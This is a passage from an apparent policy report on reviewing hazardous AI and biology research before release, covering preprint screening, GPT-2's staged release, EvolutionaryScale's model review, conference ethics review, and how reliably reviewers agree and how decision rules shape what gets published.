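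Of the 31 papers that recognised the danger, 23% offered a concrete countermeasure, and the rest gave only general advice or none. Among the other papers, 4% offered one. The review treats this difference as having disappeared because it was not statistically significant, but with so few papers a real difference could easily miss significance.

### Preprint servers

Preprint servers have less time and information than conferences. Staff and outside scientists check biology and medicine papers before bioRxiv and medRxiv post them. Richard Sever, a co-founder of both servers, told the National Academies workshop that they screen for potentially dangerous material and examine riskier papers more closely. He compared this to the extra review that the American Society for Microbiology's journals give to flagged papers, but said the servers need more resources and "a process for knowing what is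 something we should worry about".

Escalation works only if the first reader recognises the problem. That is fairly easy when a paper describes a dangerous experiment on a known pathogen, but much harder when it describes software or supplies one missing step in a method that other papers describe. Some workshop participants noted that preprint servers work quickly and have no clear guidelines for assessing risk.

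AI researchers mostly use arXiv, a preprint server that covers physics, mathematics and computer science. Its volunteer moderators check whether a submission is on a subject the server covers, is in the right category, and looks like scholarly work that a referee could assess. They can refuse a paper or move it to another category. They do not check whether a paper's results are correct, and their published criteria concern scholarship much more than misuse. A well-written paper with a dangerous appendix would meet most of those criteria. A moderator might still object to the appendix, but moderators are not instructed to look for dangerous material.

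Jennifer Gibson told the workshop that human curators at the data repository Dryad check every submission for sensitive material and help researchers decide what to release openly. If Dryad decides not to publish a dataset, its staff refer the researchers to a repository with controlled access, so they have less reason to post the data on a site that checks nothing. A preprint server could do the same for a paper's hazardous supplements, provided that a suitable repository exists.

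### GPT-2 and staged release

AI companies can review a model or paper before anyone outside sees it. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper about the model but released only a small version. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the training data and code, because people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It promised to revisit the decision in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how convincing the model's text was and whether software could detect it.

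Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of stopping academics from checking its work. The company probably overestimated the harm. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 is far less capable than models that anyone can now download. But the lack of observed misuse is only weak evidence that the decision was wrong, because OpenAI was withholding the most capable version for most of that time, and people can seldom tell which model wrote a piece of spam or propaganda.

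In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full-sized GPT-2, working from OpenAI's paper and other public material. The paper therefore disclosed enough for a capable team to rebuild the model, and withholding it delayed such a team by about six months. Withholding it may have protected better against people who could not train a large model themselves. A company planning a staged release has to account for what its paper discloses, even if it never releases the model.

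A good embargo needs a date for reconsidering the decision and a plan for learning something in the meantime, and the staged release did have both. A company that withholds a model with neither is only delaying the decision.

### EvolutionaryScale's protein model

Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that develops AI models of proteins, described a more formal review at the National Academies workshop. Staff first test a model on a fixed set of tasks, such as predicting protein structures and designing proteins in areas of concern. They use peaceful proxy tasks, and examine how much a precaution such as removing some of the training data would reduce the risk.

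Outside experts then use set criteria to assess whether the model makes harm more likely or lowers the barriers to misuse, and whether the benefits to science and public health outweigh the risks. If they see a need for precautions, the company can filter certain sequences, offer the model only through its own servers, limit access to vetted partners or release it in stages.

For its model ESM-3, the company removed millions of viral sequences from the training data, including some from dangerous pathogens that the US government regulates, and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. This largely preserved the model's usefulness but made it worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus would survive and spread. Researchers who study viruses or develop vaccines were affected most. Sofroniew called the approach cautious and said the company would keep considering whether to include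 such sequences in future models.

Of the reviews described here, this one comes closest to assessing marginal hazard, because reviewers deciding whether a model "lowers barriers" have to consider how high the barriers already are. But EvolutionaryScale asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, which limits speculation but also discourages them from considering how hazardous the model will become as other tools improve. The company also chose the experts and the criteria, and kept the final decision. The review shows that a small company can do this work, but it gives no assurance that the process would work at a company that does not want to hear unfavorable findings.

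Other organisations are still working out how to conduct such reviews. Girish Patangay told the workshop that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds, builds and hosts biological models, had struggled to find guidance and so built its own risk framework with outside experts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is extending the reviews it uses for dangerous biology to computational work. According to Jim Brase, its staff make decisions with partners every day about releasing data and models, but lack the tools and policies to make them consistently and defensibly.

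### Going round a gate

An author whose paper is refused at one venue can submit it to another. Suppose that five conferences would each refuse a hazardous paper nine times out of ten, and that they decide independently. The chance that all five refuse it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so an author who keeps trying has a 41% chance of publishing. Stricter review at one conference would lower that chance only a little, to 34% if that conference always refused.

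When a refused paper is resubmitted, the new referees will often not know about the refusal. NeurIPS tells its referees not to look for previous reviews of a resubmitted paper, because doing so might reveal who the authors are. The rule protects fair refereeing, but a concern from the earlier review is lost unless someone raises it again.

An author may not need a conference to disclose methods. NeurIPS accepts papers that are already online as preprints, and ethics reviewers at ICML and NeurIPS see only finished papers, so the methods may have been public for months by the time a reviewer objects. Anthony Gitter told the workshop that many developers of biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and post their models and results on their own websites. Conferences and journals can withhold recognition from these developers, who seem to have little interest in it.

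Review before publication works mainly on authors who are willing to listen. Most researchers do not want to help an attacker, so a screener who points out an overlooked hazard before a paper appears can change what a well-meaning author posts everywhere. The same advice is nearly useless after publication, and a refusal without an explanation may lead the author to publish elsewhere.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell each new conference about earlier ethics flags, including the type of concern and whether they changed the research or dispute the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern, without the ordinary referees learning about the earlier review. This would keep a concern from being lost when a paper is rejected, but it depends on authors being honest and conferences taking part, and it would not cover work posted on a personal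 website.

### Moving review earlier

If a finished paper is hard to stop, reviewers could look at the project earlier. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before researchers collect data and run experiments. Researchers could still change the design then. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, for instance, they could choose harmless stand-ins for hazardous tasks, or write the code so that they can publish the scoring without the elicitation method. Either change could take a lot of work once the evaluation is finished.

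Funders can act earlier still. The Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024 and led by the biosecurity non-profit NTI, encourages governments, foundations and investors to review biosecurity before they award money. Its founding signatories include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Jamie Yassif of NTI told the workshop that such reviews can catch risks before research begins, especially outside the United States, and that the signatories have increasingly turned to AI models. Researchers who are turned down can try other funders, as they can try other journals, but working without funding is much harder than releasing results without a publisher.

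Speakers disagreed about who should assess the risks. Patangay said that funders are less able to do this than the people building the models. Brase doubted that government funders would have the motivation or the expertise. Michael Imperiale replied in effect that researchers are not much better placed, since they are experts in their work but optimistic about its value. He had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, until he joined the US government's biosecurity advisory board. Gibson did not want the responsibility to fall on researchers, and suggested that universities build teams to help them decide which data to share.

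Probably no single group can judge the marginal hazard of disclosing a method. Researchers can describe what the method does, a security specialist can say what an attacker lacks, and the funder can require both assessments before releasing the money. Review by funders depends on an outside funder, so an AI company that pays for its own evaluations would have to invite outside review, or a government would have to require it.

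### What review costs authors with few resources

A review costs roughly the same for a small project as for a large one. A hypothetical $10,000 expert assessment would add 0.1% to a company's $10 million project budget and 10% to an academic project's $100,000 budget. Restricting access costs more, because someone has to check applicants and maintain a secure system for years. Yassif said that independent academics and small start-ups cannot afford this and that government funders should pay for it. Without that funding, authors who cannot afford to restrict access must publish either everything or nothing.

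Delay is harder on academic researchers than on companies. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* notes that a detailed ethics review can hold up feedback and the final decision. A company can put its report on its website while it waits, but a doctoral student may need the acceptance to graduate or find a job. Unnecessary flags make delays worse, and ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warns that flagging too many papers burdens reviewers and may hold back valuable research.

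Ethics review also takes volunteers' time. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. If referees flagged 3.2% of the 2025 submissions, as they did in the main track in 2023, ethics reviewers would have about 690 papers to read. With two reviewers per paper and five papers each, the conference would need at least 276 people, many of them from outside machine learning. A hurried volunteer is unlikely to spend two days checking what an attacker could already find.

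Several workshop participants favoured a tiered system, with a few quick questions for most projects and a full review only when an answer is worrying. This would spare most small teams the expense of a full review, but the system depends on good questions. A team could truthfully answer "no" to every question about pathogens and still publish an elicitation method that also works on pathogen-related tasks. Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking less-resourced scientists for input when designing access controls, since they may lack the institutional backing that such controls often rely on.

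Authors who hold something back usually get no credit for it, because universities reward publications. Gibson suggested that researchers could formally submit a risk analysis to their funder, institution or preprint server. This would let someone else check the analysis, and would give the researchers something to put on a CV.

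## Whether reviewers agree with one another

Conferences, journals, companies and evaluators all rely on a few people to judge a hazard. If those people would disagree about the same report, what reaches the public depends partly on who reviews it.

James Diggans told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions ranged widely when they considered the study of DNA screening before publication. The least risk-tolerant reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and more formal norms for deciding which ones are significant, so that people "don't talk past each other".

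Nick Sofroniew had the opposite experience at EvolutionaryScale. The outside experts who assessed the company's protein model agreed fairly easily, and he thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. He may be right, but the panels also had different things to judge. Sofroniew's experts were assessing a model, with criteria and possible precautions already laid out, while Diggans's were assessing a paper about a weakness in a defence. Telling reviewers to set aside speculative risks also produces agreement partly because it removes the subject they disagree about.

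### Measured agreement

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) measured how much reviewers of dual-use research agree with one another. They recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. Working alone, each person answered questions adapted from US government guidance, rated the project's overall risk from one to five, and chose which of eight precautions to recommend. On two projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points. The experts disagreed with one another about as much as the students did.

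Two experts chosen at random agreed on 60% of the precautions for the same project, only slightly more than chance would produce. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, or about 30%. Two people who each picked 30% of the list at random would agree on about 58% of it (0.3² + 0.7²), mostly because both left the same precautions out. The precaution closest to a decision about disclosure was planning how to communicate the results, which might include redacting details. Experts and students together recommended it in 58 of 100 assessments, close to an even split.

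Real committees probably disagree less than the reviewers in Greene and colleagues' study. The study used projects that had already raised some concern, so few were obviously safe or obviously dangerous, and its reviewers could not question the researchers or talk to one another. But evaluators most need reliable judgements on borderline cases.

Agreement is somewhat better on a narrower question. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts to rate 430 cybersecurity requests on a four-level scale, according to how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting a minimal correct answer. The experts used written definitions and worked examples. Pairs of experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time and came within one level of each other 86.8% of the time. The team also grouped the levels into safe and risky, and pairs agreed on the group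 82.4% of the time. This implies that the three experts did not all choose the same group for about a quarter of the requests.

The three experts' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The experts could ask to see a language model's opinion before answering, which may have brought their ratings closer together.

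Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, report closer agreement among three experts who used a rubric to score the harmfulness of AI models' answers on chemical and biological topics. Their intraclass correlation, another statistic that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.85. An AI model that scored the same kind of answers roughly preserved the experts' ranking but gave scores 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A journal could use such a model to sort reports for human reviewers, but it would flag too many reports if it applied a cut-off meant for experts' scores to the model's scores.

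The statistics in these studies are not directly comparable, but people plausibly agree more about how complete a text is than about what strangers might do with a project's results. Neither kind of agreement establishes the marginal hazard of a disclosure. The cybersecurity experts, for example, judged only how actionable an answer was, without having to consider what an attacker could already find. Nobody seems to have given several reviewers the same evaluation report and measured how much they agree on the hazard of publishing each part.

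Reviewers also disagree on this scale about things other than hazards. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compared the decisions of two independent committees on the same papers at NeurIPS 2021. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed about 37.5%. Bengio and colleagues, who organised that year's ethics review, list getting ethics reviewers to agree on what counts as an ethical issue among their continuing challenges.

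### How the three groups differ

Evaluators, journals and biosecurity reviewers also have different defaults for disclosure. The table is a rough reading of their written rules and recorded decisions, and members of each group vary a good deal. AI evaluators have two rows because their reporting rules have opposite defaults.

| Group | Criterion weighed most | Default | Error feared most |
|---|---|---|---|
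| AI evaluators who follow the Frontier Model Forum | Usability, judged by type of detail | Withhold unless confident that sharing is safe | Giving attackers a method or a model's weakness |
| AI evaluators who follow STREAM or ISED | Usability, judged by type of detail | Publish unless there is a reason to withhold | Safety claims that nobody can check |
| Journals | Availability, then usability | Publish in full | Suppressing sound research, or printing it without its methods |
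| Biosecurity reviewers | Usability, together with the scale of the possible harm | Leave research open unless it meets a definition of concern | Missing a rare finding that could do grave harm |

Journals mostly follow their default out of habit. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of life-science journals by Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Only 7.7% of the 155 journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* adds that editors have had to decide on these manuscripts without clear government guidance.

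People within one field can also disagree about how open to be by default. At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter wanted open science unless there was a very specific need for control. Michael Imperiale questioned whether total openness should still be the starting point in biology.

Reviewers who agree on every fact can still reach different decisions if they weigh errors differently. Suppose two reviewers both think there is a 20% chance that a passage is seriously hazardous. One thinks that publishing a hazardous passage is nine times as bad as withholding a harmless one, so she should withhold anything with more than a 10% chance of being hazardous. The other thinks the two errors are equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he publishes the passage that she withholds. More evidence about the passage would settle their disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below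 10% or above 50%. This may explain much of what Diggans saw when his reviewers' opinions followed their tolerance for risk.

Evaluators, editors and biosecurity reviewers would probably agree on whether to disclose a margin of error, which is harmless, or the answer key to a test on real hazardous material. They would be more likely to disagree about a powerful elicitation method that a team had developed on harmless tasks. An evaluator following the Forum's rules would share it only with trusted networks. An editor would see a useful method with no mention of weapons and publish it. A biosecurity reviewer working from a list of pathogens would never receive it.

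None of the groups gives much weight to who could act on a description. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* notes that it is hard to know how someone might misuse knowledge without extraordinary insight into that person's mind and plans. Reviewers therefore have to imagine the attacker themselves, and one who pictures a lone amateur will reach a different answer from one who pictures a well-funded group. Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers basic public facts, such as roughly how many people have a certain skill and how large the major terrorist organisations are.

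### How the decision rule changes the result

Diggans's panel in effect let any one reviewer remove an item. If ten reviewers each wrongly object to a harmless item 10% of the time, and they judge independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The authors would then have to remove the item about 65% of the time, and a report with twenty harmless items would lose thirteen of them on average.

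Requiring more than one objection blocks fewer harmless items but lets more hazardous ones through, especially those that only a specialist would recognise. In the table, each of the ten reviewers has an assumed 30% chance of recognising a hazardous item.

| Objections needed to remove an item | Chance of removing a harmless item | Chance of removing a hazardous item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
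| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% | 5% |

If 5 items in 100 are hazardous, a single-objection rule removes about 62 of the 95 harmless items, and a two-objection rule removes about 25 but lets through 0.6 more hazardous items on average. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a hazardous item could do. A majority vote does very badly here because most reviewers cannot see the problem. Real reviewers share training and talk to one another, so their mistakes overlap, and a single-objection rule would probably remove fewer items of both kinds than the table shows.

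A panel's agreed score can follow its most critical member even when no member has a veto. *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* describes three reviewers who scored the strength of published studies separately and then agreed on a score together. Their separate scores barely agreed, with an alpha of 0.16. The agreed score equalled the lowest separate score in 21 of 27 cases and was one level higher in the other six. The research team took this as a sign that discussion uncovers problems that individuals miss. That explanation is reasonable for flaws in a study's design, which colleagues can check once someone points them out, but it is less convincing for hazards, because reviewers usually cannot check whether an imagined misuse would work.

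The dual-use ratings show how much the decision rule can matter. Two of the eight experts who answered the question wanted to stop a project that used insects to spread a protective virus among crops. If a quarter of all experts would say the same, Greene and colleagues calculate that about 24% of five-person committees, the minimum size under US policy, would have no member who wanted to stop it. The other 76% would stop the project if one objection were enough, but only about 10% of all committees would stop it by majority vote. Eight people are a small sample, and discussion could change these figures in either direction. The US biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 for printing Fouchier's H5N1 paper, but would have refused if any member could have blocked it.

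### When any one group can publish

Suppose that ten groups separately hold the same harmful finding, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each group's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of groups. Everyone in their model is unbiased and wants the best for the world, but the finding can still come out because the group with the most favourable estimate decides for all the others.

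They treat a veto as the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. An evaluation can suffer from both problems. Nine groups might each remove harmless material because one reviewer objected, while a tenth publishes the hazardous part. The nine reports are then less useful, and attackers can still read the hazardous part in the tenth.

Bostrom and colleagues consider three remedies. The groups can share their information and reasoning, but this may be impractical or may itself spread the hazard. A group that cannot consult the others can demand a larger expected benefit before it publishes, because its own estimate may be the most optimistic. In their example, typical errors are as large as the typical benefit or harm, which they set at 1. A lone group would then publish at any estimated net benefit above 0, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with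 two groups and 1 with four. The groups can also agree to follow a majority vote, which does nearly as well in the model as knowing the true value.

These remedies suit evaluators who know roughly how many others have the same finding. They are harder to apply when the finding is a prompt that anyone with a good model might discover, because nobody can count the other groups that have found it. The majority vote also depends on evaluators being as likely to overestimate a hazard as to underestimate it. If most evaluators lack the biological knowledge to see a hazard, they will outvote the few who have it.

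Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves raise the objection that much progress has come from people who ignored their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have done good in the past mainly because other pressures discouraged it too strongly. The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the same objection its main argument.

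The objection is much stronger for evaluation results than for methods. An evaluator who reveals that a company ignored a failed safety test resembles Ellsberg, and can usually reveal it without publishing the prompts. A majority of developers might well vote against publishing a result that embarrasses them all, so a rule of deference should cover only the details that could help an attacker.

### What might reduce the disagreement

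Most of the evidence on remedies comes from neighbouring kinds of review. Shared categories, which Diggans asked for, help only if reviewers give them the same meaning. In *Discrepancy review*, reviewers compared scientific papers with the plans registered beforehand. They often disagreed about whether a discrepancy was negligible, minor or major, partly because some used "negligible" where others used "minor". Rating information hazards "low", "moderate" or "high" would probably cause the same problem. The cybersecurity scale is a better model because each level describes how much expertise an attacker would still need. An evaluator could similarly define the lowest hazard level as one where the description gives a trained person nothing they would not find in a two-day search.

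Written reasons show what a disagreement is about. The largest gap between the experts and students in the dual-use study concerned making psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, in bacteria. Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups differed over whether illegal drugs counted as a dual-use problem at all, which a line of instructions could have settled. They recommend that reviewers name the specific harm they fear and how it would come about. Committee members should also write down their views privately and share them before any discussion, so that a confident or senior colleague does not sway the rest. A reviewer with a veto should have to explain why the item's marginal hazard is high, which would make it harder to object out of general unease.

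Set questions make reviewers consider the same points but do not reliably lead them to the same answers. In the dual-use study, the experts' ratings differed widely even though all of them had first worked through a detailed set of questions. The students rated each project before and after the questions, and their average rating hardly changed. *Structured peer review*, an account of a pilot at 23 journals, reports that referees' partial agreement on set questions ranged from 52%, on whether the statistics were sound, to 72%, on how well the manuscript flowed.

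Training may help more, at least with factual questions. *STARD 2015 was reproducible in a large set of studies on glaucoma* compares junior raters with a senior one on a checklist of what papers about diagnostic tests should report. On kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, a junior doctor trained in that kind of research scored 0.93, while a pharmacologist with experience in a different kind of review scored 0.55. Checking whether a paper reports something is much easier than judging what an attacker could do with it, so training in hazard review would probably achieve less.

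Reviewers who use the same questions can also agree about the wrong things. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 yes-or-no questions from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. Eleven concern the organism and its effects, three concern the consequences of misuse, and one concerns whether others could use the knowledge or technology for malicious purposes. None covers what is already available. Two people reviewing an evaluation done entirely on computers could agree on almost every answer and still disagree on the malicious-use question, the one that mattered. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes standard screening questions and a national advisory panel for difficult cases. A single panel that saw many cases could decide more consistently than separate committees, but its blind spots would affect every institution.

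Averaging scores reduces random error but not errors that all the reviewers share. If each reviewer's score is typically off by one point on a five-point scale, the average of five independent reviewers is typically off by about 0.45 points, and the average of ten by about 0.32. When reviewers estimate the hazard directly, the choice between mean and median also matters. Suppose nine reviewers think that a passage would raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, and the tenth thinks it would raise it by 1 point. The mean is about 0.11, eleven times what nearly everyone thinks, because the tenth reviewer's estimate accounts for most of it. The median is 0.01, the same as it would be without the tenth reviewer. Before choosing either figure, the panel should ask the tenth reviewer for a reason, because a specialist who has noticed a missing step and a colleague who is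 simply more anxious could give the same estimate.
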